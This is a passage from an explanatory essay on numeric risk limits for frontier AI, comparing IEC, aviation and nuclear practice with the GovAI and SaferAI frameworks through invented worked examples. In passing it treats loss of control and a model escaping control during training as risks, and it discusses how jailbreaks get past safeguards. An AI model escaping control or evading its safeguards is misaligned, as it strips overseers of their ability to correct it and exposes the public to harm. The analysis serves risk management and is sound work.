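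The frequencies have little authority. A draft of the standard's fifth part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), presents the table as an example of how an industry could fill one in. Regulators, the companies that create a risk and the people exposed to it are meant to agree on the frequencies for each industry. The draft suggests that "frequent" could mean more than ten times a year. If the other classes moved by the same factor, an accident with several deaths would become intolerable only above once in ten years, 10,000 times laxer than 1 in 100,000 a year. The IEC's summary of the 2010 edition still describes such methods as simplified illustrations.

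The method for using the frequencies may be more useful for AI than the frequencies themselves. An engineer divides the tolerable frequency of an accident by its frequency without protection. The result is the largest fraction of cases in which the protection may fail. If a model without safeguards would give rise to one biological attack every 100 years, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year would mean that the safeguards could fail to stop at most one attack in 1,000. The IEC draft also bars engineers from claiming a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 for a protection system that rarely has to act, even if their calculations show a lower rate.

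### Adding up the limits

Wasil and colleagues give no time period for any of the limits. Their one worked example applies a limit to a single developer, but they don't set a general rule for whether a limit covers one model, one developer or the whole industry.

Take one developer first. If it used its full allowance for all eight harms, the probability that at least one of them happens would be at most

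4 × 0.00001 + 2 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.001 = 0.00224

or about 0.22%, which is 1 in 446. If the harms were independent of one another, the figure would hardly change. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would fall to 0.1%, the largest single limit. Concentration of power and economic shock account for 89% of the sum. The four harms with the strictest limits, which are probably the ones most likely to kill many people, add up to only 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000.

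The limits don't specify a period or scope, which makes a very large difference to the overall risk when there are several developers. The table below gives the chance of at least one harm over ten years, assuming that ten developers each keep four models in service throughout and that every risk is exactly at its limit and independent of the others.

| What each limit covers | Four strictest harms | All eight harms |
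|---|---|---|
| The whole industry, for the decade | 0.004% | 0.22% |
| The whole industry, per year | 0.04% | 2.2% |
| One developer, per year | 0.4% | 20% |
| One model, per year | 1.6% | 59% |

A regulator that adopted the paper's figures without specifying the period and scope they cover could be permitting anything from a 1 in 446 chance of a serious harm to a chance high enough to make one probable. These are not forecasts, since some developers would presumably stay well below their limits.

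The independence assumption is doubtful too. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one company's model may well exist in another's. Shared flaws don't change the expected number of catastrophes, but they make it less likely that at least one happens and more likely that several happen together. The FAA addresses a similar problem by telling aircraft makers whose calculations assume independent failures to look for common causes, such as a design or maintenance error that affects several systems at once.

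Aviation regulators avoided the problem of separate limits adding up by setting a total for all catastrophic failure conditions first, then dividing it among them. An AI regulator could do the same. Suppose it allowed the whole industry a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing any of the four harms with the strictest limits. Split equally among ten developers, that would be 1 in 1 million each, or 1 in 4 million for each harm, which is 40 times stricter than the paper's limit.

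Nobody knows how many developers there will be. Each new company would either raise the total or force the regulator to cut the existing companies' shares, perhaps after they had designed their safeguards around them. Similar uncertainty about future reactors was one reason British nuclear regulators switched to per-plant limits. For AI, reserving part of the total for newcomers may be more practical, although the regulator would have to guess how much. The row for "other major threats to national security" poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because it has one allowance for an unknown number of threats. Giving each new threat its own row would raise the total each time.

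For some harms, limits on individual developers don't work well even if they add up to the right total. If a terrorist used one company's model to make a biological weapon, the risk would fairly clearly count against that company's limit. An economic shock would more likely come from many companies' models replacing workers at the same time. Each company could then argue, perhaps correctly, that the shock would have happened without it. Under the "but for" test that Koessler and colleagues start from, none of them would have caused it, and all of them could be within their limits while the shock was close to certain. A limit on economic shock probably has to apply to the whole industry, with the government responsible for keeping the risk within it.

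### Cyberattacks and loss of control

The table sets the same limit for widespread loss of control as for offensive cyber capabilities, although the worst outcome of loss of control is far more severe. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people means 0.01 expected deaths, while loss of control that kills all 8 billion people means 80,000. Keeping expected deaths equal, as a limit line with a slope of −1 does, would require a limit of about 1 in 800 billion for extinction.

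Loss of control would not necessarily lead to extinction. If it did so one time in 1,000, the paper's limit would permit a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction. That would still be 80 expected deaths, which is 8,000 times the figure for the cyberattack.

The top category in the common version of the IEC table is for several deaths, and the FAA's is for two or more, so the usual engineering scales don't help set limits for much larger death tolls. That is reasonable for machinery and aircraft, where even the worst accident kills a limited number of people. Below the top category, both scales set stricter limits for worse outcomes. The AI table also does this by setting a stricter limit for biological weapons than for misinformation, but it has no stricter level for outcomes that could kill everyone.

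Apart from the number of deaths, another reason to separate the two is that after a terrible cyberattack, a government would know more about the risk and could tighten the rules. After a permanent loss of control, it might not be able to learn from the event or change the rules. A regulator could split the row in two, keeping the limit of 1 in 100,000 for cases that people could reverse and setting a far stricter limit for those they could not, as later proposals do for extinction.

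## GovAI's method for deciding how much risk is acceptable

Also in June 2024, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a paper on risk thresholds. The paper is about how a regulator or company should choose a limit and how far to rely on it afterwards. It doesn't propose a specific limit, even as an illustration. They found no good general guidance on this, so they looked at how regulators had done it in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and the transport of hazardous materials.

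### What the limit covers

Koessler and colleagues would decide what a limit covers before deciding how strict it should be. All else equal, they think a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period, because it then covers a smaller part of the overall risk. Their example is the US rocket rules, which replaced three limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ with one of 10⁻⁴. The single limit is also more flexible. A launch with a debris risk of 80 × 10⁻⁶ and no other risk would have exceeded the old debris limit but meets the new one. Similarly, a single limit for all AI-related deaths would let a company run a higher biological risk if it reduced the risk from cyberattacks.

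The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2014), which proposed the single limit, treats the rocket limits as limits on the expected number of casualties, not on the probability of an accident. A limit of 10⁻⁴ therefore allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty, or a 1 in 10 million chance of 1,000. The limit applies to each launch, so the total risk allowed per year grows with the number of launches. If an AI limit applied to each release, the yearly total would likewise grow with the number of models released.

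A yearly limit for the whole company avoids this. A regulator could include weapons plots that take longer than a year by counting every attack that begins with a model's help during the year.

Causation is harder, because AI companies could object that a general-purpose model is like electricity, since nobody can foresee all its uses and the supplier isn't responsible for most of them. Koessler and colleagues think this concern is valid, but that courts already deal with it, as tort and criminal law require more than mere causation. They propose specifying which effects count. They think the case for a limit on the developer is strongest where a single event does large-scale harm and no downstream developer can be held accountable instead. On that test, a biological attack planned with the company's own chatbot would count, but discrimination by a lender's software that runs on the company's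 model probably would not.

Koessler and colleagues also suggest starting with harms that are fairly easy to measure, such as deaths, while researchers develop measures for discrimination or social disruption. Separate limits for deaths from biological, chemical and cyber causes could also help, partly because different government departments hold the relevant information.

### Three ways to choose the level

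Some regulators have looked at the risks people already accept. HSE compared nuclear power with dangerous jobs and driving, and the NRC compared it with coal, its main competitor. But people choose the risk of driving, unlike the risks of someone else's technology, so HSE divided the accepted risk by ten. *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey by Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues for the US Federal Railroad Administration, cites a 1969 estimate that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times higher when they are voluntary. The survey puts the yearly risk of dying in a road vehicle at 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing that by ten gives a limit of about 1 in 130,000, and dividing it by 1,000 gives about 1 in 13 million.

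Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. According to Koessler and colleagues, this may be why so many of them use the same individual risk limit of one in a million per year. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right. Ehrhart and colleagues also borrowed limits. For natural gas trains, they recommended the limits in a fire-safety standard for natural gas plants, partly because those fell in the middle of the range they had found. They acknowledged that no mathematical model can determine whether a level of risk is acceptable.

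Few regulators have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The main exception is shipping, where Skjong and Eknes (2002), in *Societal risk and societal benefits*, outlined a way to account for an activity's importance to society. Maritime regulators later estimated how much benefit it takes to outweigh the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good data and an excellent safety record, and used company revenue as the measure of benefit. Suppose, with made-up figures, that airlines bring in $1 billion in revenue for every death that occurs. A class of ships with $50 million in annual revenue could then cause at most 0.05 expected deaths a year, or one death every 20 years.

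Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances, which would make the limit too strict. But the limit could also be far too lax. With the same made-up ratio, an AI company with revenue of $50 billion would be allowed to cause 50 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 5% yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, most of whom might never have been its customers.

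Ehrhart and colleagues rejected cost-benefit analysis for natural gas trains because it requires putting a price on human life, and because a change in economic conditions could make a previously approved activity unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues agree that such analysis is extremely difficult, but think it may be necessary for AI because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits, and so no obvious risk limit to copy. Later sections cover economic models that attempt the calculation.

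### The range of limits for 1,000 deaths

Koessler and colleagues, citing the Ehrhart survey, report that societal limits on the frequency of accidents with 1,000 deaths range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year. The table gives several of the survey's limits, calculated for 1,000 deaths.

| Limit | Applies to | Unacceptable above, per year | Acceptable below, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous goods | Communities near a route or port | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
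| US fire-safety standard | One natural gas plant | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Belgium | One installation | 10⁻⁸ | No separate level |
| Netherlands | One installation | 10⁻⁹ | No separate level |
| Switzerland | One installation, or 100 metres of road tunnel | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Koessler and colleagues put the UK's acceptable level at 10⁻⁶, but the survey's formula (10⁻⁴ divided by the number of deaths) gives 10⁻⁷. Their Swiss figures match the survey.

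At 1,000 deaths, the UK's maximum is 100,000 times higher than Switzerland's, but much of that gap comes from how the two countries draw their limits rather than from their attitudes to risk. The Swiss line has a slope of −2 and the British one a slope of −1, so the gap widens as accidents get larger, starting from a factor of 1,000 at ten deaths. The Swiss limit can also apply to a stretch of road only 100 metres long. A ten-kilometre tunnel has 100 such stretches, which together could have a frequency of 10⁻⁷ at 1,000 deaths. That is still 1,000 times stricter than the British limit, though a Swiss tunnel isn't really equivalent to a community near a British route.

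The range IAPS used, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰, is for the maximum risk that regulators permit, while GovAI's is for the lower level at which they consider a risk acceptable without further reductions. GovAI's range therefore looks stricter, but it is close to the IAPS figures for that lower level, which ran from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹². A company that took 10⁻⁶ from the GovAI paper as its absolute maximum would be 100 times stricter than the British rule behind that figure.

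### Costs and uncertainty

A regulator can allow for the money and time that safeguards take by loosening the limit itself, or by setting two levels and considering costs only for risks between them, under the ALARP rule. HSE's guidance also rules out weighing benefits once a risk is above the maximum. Koessler and colleagues interpret this as a rule for applying a limit, and think that whoever sets the limit should always consider the benefits.

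Risk estimates will often be wrong, so any limit will sometimes block a safe model or allow a dangerous one. A regulator who wants to keep the true risk below 10⁻⁴, and who thinks estimates may be ten times too low, could set the limit at 10⁻⁵. But that limit would also block a model whose risk was correctly estimated at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger safety margin for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear regulators similarly lower the limit for larger accidents, from 10⁻⁵ per year for ten deaths to 10⁻⁹ for 1,000.

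GovAI would prefer regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company gets the revenue from a release while the public bears much of the risk, so the company has little incentive to choose a limit that suits everyone.

### Arguments for and against limits

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds:

1. They concern harm to society directly, whereas a company with only capability thresholds may end up guarding against a harmless capability.
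2. They can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for every kind of harm. This helps a company to spend its safety budget consistently.
3. They tie risk estimates to decisions, so a company can't produce an estimate and then ignore it.
4. A company that fixes its limit in advance can't look at an estimate and decide that the risk was acceptable all along.
5. They leave the choice of safeguards open. Regulators don't have to prescribe measures that may soon be out of date, and companies have a reason to find cheaper or better ones.

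The arguments about commitment (3 and 4) seem the most important. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could spend its safety budget consistently by estimating its risks, without setting any limit. The freedom to choose safeguards also makes enforcement harder, because a regulator has to check each company's estimates and may need to produce its own.

GovAI's main worry is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst risks are rare events or ones that nobody has thought of. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

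A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. This weakens the argument about commitment, since a company that can't move the limit may adjust the estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and splitting up the work, so that, for example, one assessor estimates how much a model helps someone acquire a biological weapon and another estimates how much it helps them release it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily aim for a particular overall estimate. But small biases multiply, so if five assessors each shade their estimate down by 30%, the overall estimate comes out 83% too low.

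Finally, people disagree about the value judgements behind a limit, such as how much weight to give future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. That seems right, since a company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk, though the public has no way of knowing what it is.

### Informing decisions without determining them

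Other industries mostly use risk thresholds directly. A company estimates the risk of an activity and compares it with the threshold. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. Regulators and companies can also use thresholds indirectly, to help them write more specific rules. The NRC uses its safety goals this way when it judges whether nuclear plants need new general requirements.

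For AI, Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company would choose a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and make those its capability thresholds. It would then base most decisions on capability tests, which are much less uncertain than risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to. This can make capability thresholds too strict, for instance if malicious actors have no access to the model. The company would also compare its risk estimates directly with the risk threshold, as a backup in case the capability thresholds were badly chosen or out of date.

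Until risk estimates improve, GovAI wants the limit to inform decisions in both uses but not determine them. A company that crossed it might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto a release. There is some precedent for flexibility even in an industry with firm numeric limits. In January 2016 the FAA published *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* after SpaceX asked it to waive the limit of 0.00003 expected casualties from debris.

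However, the SpaceX case went to a regulator. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. Companies can nearly always make one of these arguments, which brings back much of the motivated reasoning that a limit was meant to prevent. Requiring a regulator's agreement for these exceptions too would be safer.

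### From a limit to a capability threshold

The paper describes how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold but gives no numerical example. All the inputs in the following example are invented.

Suppose a company decides its model may add at most 10⁻⁴ per year to the frequency of biological attacks that kill 1,000 or more people anywhere in the world. Suppose also that two groups a year seriously attempt such an attack and that, without AI, each has a 10% chance of success at each of four steps: obtaining the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. Each attempt then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the baseline is 2 × 10⁻⁴ successful attacks per year.

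| What the model can do | Chance of success at each step | Attacks per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
| Explain published work | 11%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Also solve practical problems in growing and preparing the agent | 11%, 14%, 12%, 10% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Guide a beginner through every step | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 32 × 10⁻⁴ | 30 × 10⁻⁴ |

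A model that only explains published work stays within the limit, and one that solves practical problems exceeds it. The company would therefore set its capability threshold between the two. Safeguards that prevented half of the added attacks would be enough for the model in the third row, but those for the model in the last row would have to prevent about 97%.

The answer depends heavily on the number of attempts. If there were 20 a year instead of two, every figure in the last two columns would be ten times higher, and even the model that explains published work would exceed the limit. The company can't learn this number by testing its model, and intelligence agencies probably know more about it than the company does.

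Testing each step separately could also mislead. The limit allows attacks to become 1.5 times as frequent. If a model helped with only one step, the company could let success at that step rise from 10% to 15%. But a model that raised all four steps to 14% would pass four separate tests with a 15% cut-off and add 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ attacks per year, nearly six times the allowed increase. If the model helped equally with all four steps, success at each could rise only to about 11.1%. Detecting such a small change would take a trial with about 13,000 people in each group, compared with about 700 for a rise to 15% (assuming a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that in biology, uncertain data and the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work make it harder to measure how much AI helps.

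Researchers have continued to work on the link between capabilities and risk. At GovAI, Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) works in the other direction, from capability test results to an assessment of risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) builds on Koessler and colleagues' work by using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability for each link. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists how to determine whether a risk is acceptable as an unresolved question. Developers also don't always link their capability thresholds to risk explicitly. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no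 explicit connection between that definition and the company's capability thresholds.

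## SaferAI's scheme for turning a limit into tests and safeguards

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, wants a numeric limit to determine what a company does, whereas GovAI wanted it only to inform the decision. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can start from a limit and work out which test results call for safeguards and how strong those safeguards must be. Under the framework, a company that can't make them strong enough has to stop. SaferAI has since built risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks to begin supplying the numbers the scheme needs.

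### The limit behind a capability threshold

SaferAI made its basic argument in an earlier post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. Like GovAI, it points out that companies already accept some level of risk without stating it. The post describes a conversation SaferAI's staff had often encountered, about whether Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are enough for an ASL-3 model. One person thinks the model is too dangerous because a certain kind of misuse could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% with the safeguards in place, and finds that acceptable because nobody could get it much lower and inaction seems at least as risky.

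These two people could disagree about whether the 5% estimate is right or whether a 5% risk is acceptable. Better capability tests might settle the first disagreement but not the second. A 5% chance of a million deaths is 50,000 expected deaths. SaferAI suspects that some companies already make such estimates privately but don't publish them because numbers seem unserious.

The group's main precedent for publishing rough estimates is nuclear power. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a later SaferAI post, US regulators used to argue that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were improbable enough, so they needed to estimate probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimates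 in 1975, drew intense criticism and partly rejected the findings itself in 1979. But the study had found that much of the risk came from seemingly minor events, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 developed from such events.

This is a good argument for publishing estimates before they are reliable, but a weaker one for using them to enforce a limit, because the NRC did not adopt its final safety goals until 1986, eleven years after the study. It had issued them for a trial period in 1983.

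### A 10% chance per year

Campos and colleagues call a numeric limit a "risk tolerance" and define it as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI systems. They prefer to state it as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time. For now, where severity is hard to quantify, a company could describe a harmful scenario in words and attach a probability to it. Their example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

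At exactly 10% per year, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is 65%. Whether that is too high depends on what counts as damage. SaferAI's later cyberattack models include two attacks on electricity companies, one that cuts power to tens of thousands of customers for hours or days and one that cuts it to about a million. Both would count under the limit. So would a blackout affecting around 100 million Americans for roughly a week, which Matthew van der Merwe considers in a July 2026 report listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page. That attack would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. A 10% chance per year might be tolerable for the smallest of these attacks, but it would be far too high for the largest.

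The example also does not specify whether the 10% covers one model or all models, or whether a model counts as "enabling" an attack that would have succeeded without it.

Campos and colleagues cite the FAA's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which they convert to one per 114,155 "plane years". The FAA's figure applies to each failure condition of each aircraft. A risk of 10% per year looks very lax beside it, but the comparison changes greatly with the unit. The table uses the first section's fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

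| What the aviation target covers | Catastrophic failures allowed per year | The 10% limit is |
|---|---|---|
| One failure condition, one aircraft that never lands | 0.0000088 | 11,400 times laxer |
| 100 failure conditions, one aircraft that never lands | 0.00088 | 114 times laxer |
| One failure condition, whole fleet | 0.003 | 33 times laxer |
| 100 failure conditions, whole fleet | 0.3 | about 3 times stricter |

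If the 10% is meant for all language models together, the last row is probably the fairest comparison. The harms still differ, since an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people while damage to infrastructure may kill nobody.

Campos and colleagues offered the 10% to illustrate a format and didn't derive it from anything, so the gap doesn't show that SaferAI would tolerate more risk than the FAA does. They want companies to justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. But as the gap shows, the format makes this hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether a limit departs from those norms unless its severity and scope are defined.

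SaferAI's preferred form of limit also needs care. Another of its examples, which it labels fictional, limits the chance of (presumably) more than $500 million in economic damage to 1% per year. Multiplying the two numbers gives $5 million per year. If the limit applied only to this product, a company could also meet it with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $500 billion in damage. Keeping the probability and the damage separate, as the example does, avoids this.

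### From a limit to a safeguard

The scheme has four steps:

1. A regulator sets the limit through a democratic process or, while there is no such regulator, the company sets and publishes its own.
2. The company builds a risk model for each route to harm.
3. From the risk models, it works out which test results would mean that the risk exceeds the limit. Campos and colleagues call a measurement that stands for danger a "key risk indicator".
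4. For each such result, it works out how well its safeguards must perform to bring the risk back under the limit. A measurement of how well they perform is a "key control indicator".

The most important risk indicators are scores on capability tests, but others come from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. For control indicators, Campos and colleagues suggest measuring how easily people can "jailbreak" a model (get around its safety training) or rating how hard the model is to steal.

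Most existing test scores are poor indicators of risk because nobody knows what they imply for harm. Campos and colleagues would instead start from the harm, asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to manage before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. A test made up of those tasks would have a clear meaning in a risk model.

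In SaferAI's fictional example, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, must reach security level 3 to keep within the $500 million limit. The level comes from a scale by the research organisation RAND that rates how well a developer protects a model from theft. Protection against theft would not stop a paying customer from jailbreaking the model, so a real rule would need a second control indicator for misuse by customers.

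Limit, capability and safeguard are linked, and fixing any two determines the third. In the simplest case:

risk that remains = risk without safeguards × (1 − share of the risk that safeguards stop)

A company that knows its limit and its model's capability can work out the safeguards it needs, much as engineers do under IEC 61508. If it knows its limit and its best safeguards, it can work out the most capable model it may build. If a company has published only a capability threshold and its matching safeguards, outsiders with a risk model can work out the limit it has implicitly accepted.

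The rule holds only while the risk model stays the same. If the number of attackers doubles, an AI model and safeguards that met the limit may no longer meet it. The indicators from outside the company are included partly to detect such changes.

A company whose models have several dangerous capabilities also has to divide its limit among them. Campos and colleagues compare the limit to a budget. A company that wants a model to excel at coding could allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks, leaving less for other risks. But they define the limit as the total risk society accepts from AI systems, so someone would first have to divide it among companies, and they don't explain how.

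### When the safeguards aren't good enough

If a company can't reach the level of safeguards its limit requires, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development until it can. This is much stricter than GovAI's approach, under which a company over its limit might only have to run more tests or notify its board.

They expect this to matter often, because developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks. In practice the safeguards are usually fixed, so a company controls its risk mainly by limiting how capable its models are. The hold has to apply to development as well as release, since a model could escape control during training. Companies would therefore repeat the tests throughout training. They would do most of the other work before training starts, including forecasting which thresholds the finished model will cross, partly because strong security takes a long time to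 build and commercial pressure grows as a release date approaches.

Beyond a certain level of capability, tests can no longer show that a model is harmless, so the company needs affirmative evidence of safety, as under Wasil and colleagues' proposal. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no method could yet provide strong evidence of this kind for language models, and asked companies for credible plans to develop one. Under the scheme's own rule, a company that reaches this level with only a plan should stop, because a plan is not a safeguard.

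Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, go further and doubt that a probability is enough for the worst harms. They looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain events. The FAA's rule against single failures that lead to a catastrophe is one such guarantee. Developers can't yet give such guarantees for AI because they don't design a model's inner workings by hand, so the paper calls for research on provably safe AI systems. It also suggests that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit before certifying a system for release.

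### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented, and the limit is the one from the example above. A company accepts a 1% chance per year that its model leads to a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It allots half of this to attacks on electricity companies, which gives them a 0.5% chance per year, or about 0.005 attacks per year.

The risk model assumes that 20 groups each make two serious attempts a year. An attempt has three steps: breaking into the office network, reaching the equipment that controls the grid, and causing a blackout long enough to do $500 million in damage. The company's risk indicator is its AI model's score on a hacking test designed around these steps.

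| Test score | Chance of success at each step | Attacks per year | Added by the model | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10%, 5%, 2% | 0.004 | 0 | None |
| 30% | 12%, 6%, 2% | 0.0058 | 0.0018 | None |
| 60% | 20%, 10%, 4% | 0.032 | 0.028 | 82% |
| 90% | 40%, 25%, 10% | 0.4 | 0.396 | 98.7% |

The company's current model scores 60%, so its safeguards must stop at least 82% of the added attacks. To measure this, the company gives skilled testers a month each to get useful help from the model, and 15% of them succeed. It concludes that the safeguards stop 85% of the added attacks, which leaves 0.0042 per year. That is just within the limit, so the company releases the model.

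The company's next model scores 90% partway through training. With the same safeguards, it would add 0.059 attacks per year, 12 times the limit. Better safeguards that stop 95% would leave 0.02, still four times the limit. If the company can do no better, it has to stop training or settle for a model between the current and next ones in capability, which would add no more than 0.1 attacks per year without safeguards. Moving the whole 1% budget to electricity companies wouldn't be enough, because the new model would use 2% even with the better safeguards.

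The choice of control indicator matters a great deal. If the 15% had been the success rate of a single jailbreak attempt, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed about 80% of the time. The released model would then add 0.022 attacks per year, more than four times the limit. This would be easy to miss with a benchmark that scores jailbreaks one attempt at a time.

As in the earlier example of biological attacks, the share of added attacks that safeguards must stop also depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the groups made 200 attempts a year instead of 40, safeguards for the model that scores 60% would have to stop 96% of the added attacks. With only eight attempts a year, stopping 11% would be enough.

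### What the cyberattack models found

Campos and colleagues conceded that nobody could yet show rigorously that a given level of safeguards keeps risk below a limit. SaferAI's December 2025 papers were a first attempt to close part of this gap. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, it calculates expected damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per successful attack.

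For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses without AI, the most likely values were 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts each, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. Multiplying these gives $102 million in damage a year. Some of the inputs are rough. The researchers arrived at 10 groups by assuming that 700 gangs rent ransomware from larger operators, then multiplying by a series of estimated shares, such as the 40% that both steal and encrypt data. They thought the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 40.

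SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. They estimated each number in the model assuming that attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The small-business scenario alone required 50 estimates per expert in each round, so SaferAI used human experts only for that scenario. For the other eight, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different kinds of expert, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

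Claude also made estimates for the small-business scenario:

| AI available to attackers | Expected damage per year, 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, compared with 25 times for the range of attempts in the invented example. The real uncertainty is probably even greater. The human experts disagreed more than the simulated ones and expected AI to increase the damage by much more, sometimes over ten times as much.

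The $103 million is close to the $102 million without AI, but the two were calculated differently, so their similarity doesn't show that AI had no effect. The $102 million is a product of most likely values, while the other figures come from a simulation whose average is well above its most likely value. Comparing averages, the researchers found that the AI of 2025 increased the damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce the damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. They attribute this partly to Claude's assessment that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to Claude's ranges being narrower than those for attacks without AI, which lowered the average. A result like this could mislead a company looking for evidence that its model is safe.

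SaferAI didn't compare any of these results with a limit, and it advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The comparison would have been hard anyway, because the percentiles describe uncertainty about average yearly damage. A 95th percentile of $1.75 billion means there is a 5% chance that the true average is higher, not that damage will exceed $1.75 billion one year in 20. Applying a limit on the chance of a $500 million attack requires an estimate of how often such attacks happen. The ransomware damage also comes from about 128 successful attacks a year at $0.8 million each, which are far too small to be catastrophes.

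Even for a limit on average damage, the result would depend on how cautious the regulator was. Under a hypothetical limit of $500 million a year, the most likely figure for 2025 would pass easily, but the 95th percentile would be three and a half times the limit. The limit would therefore need to state how confident a company must be that it complies. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* shows how to word such claims, using the example of 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. However, the 2025 framework sets no required level of confidence.

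The models also estimate risk without safeguards. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of the AI system, because determined attackers could get around the safeguards of the time. It could add a factor for safeguards later. The models also don't account for defenders using AI to improve their own security.

Another approach is to ask directly for the probability of a given amount of harm, which a regulator could compare with a limit. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, asked respondents how likely it was that at least one computer worm would do $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to help build such worms was widely available. However, the sample was small, and experts still dispute whether direct questions give better estimates than step-by-step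 models.

Estimates for attacks without AI may get harder to produce. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), a group that includes SaferAI staff, drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They expect researchers to lose the data on unaided attacks that models like SaferAI's start from, because attackers will adopt AI in ways that are hard to see. Researchers might then have to run trials that compare people working with and without AI. The paper also discusses the Bayesian networks of *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which can include safeguards and defences as separate events. That would fill the largest gap in SaferAI's models, but the number of probabilities to estimate can grow exponentially as a network becomes more complex, and SaferAI could recruit only nine experts for its simpler method.

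## Limits proposed for human extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argues that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be at most 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year. His figure would add a stricter level for outcomes that could kill everyone, which the example limits in *Affirmative safety* did not include.

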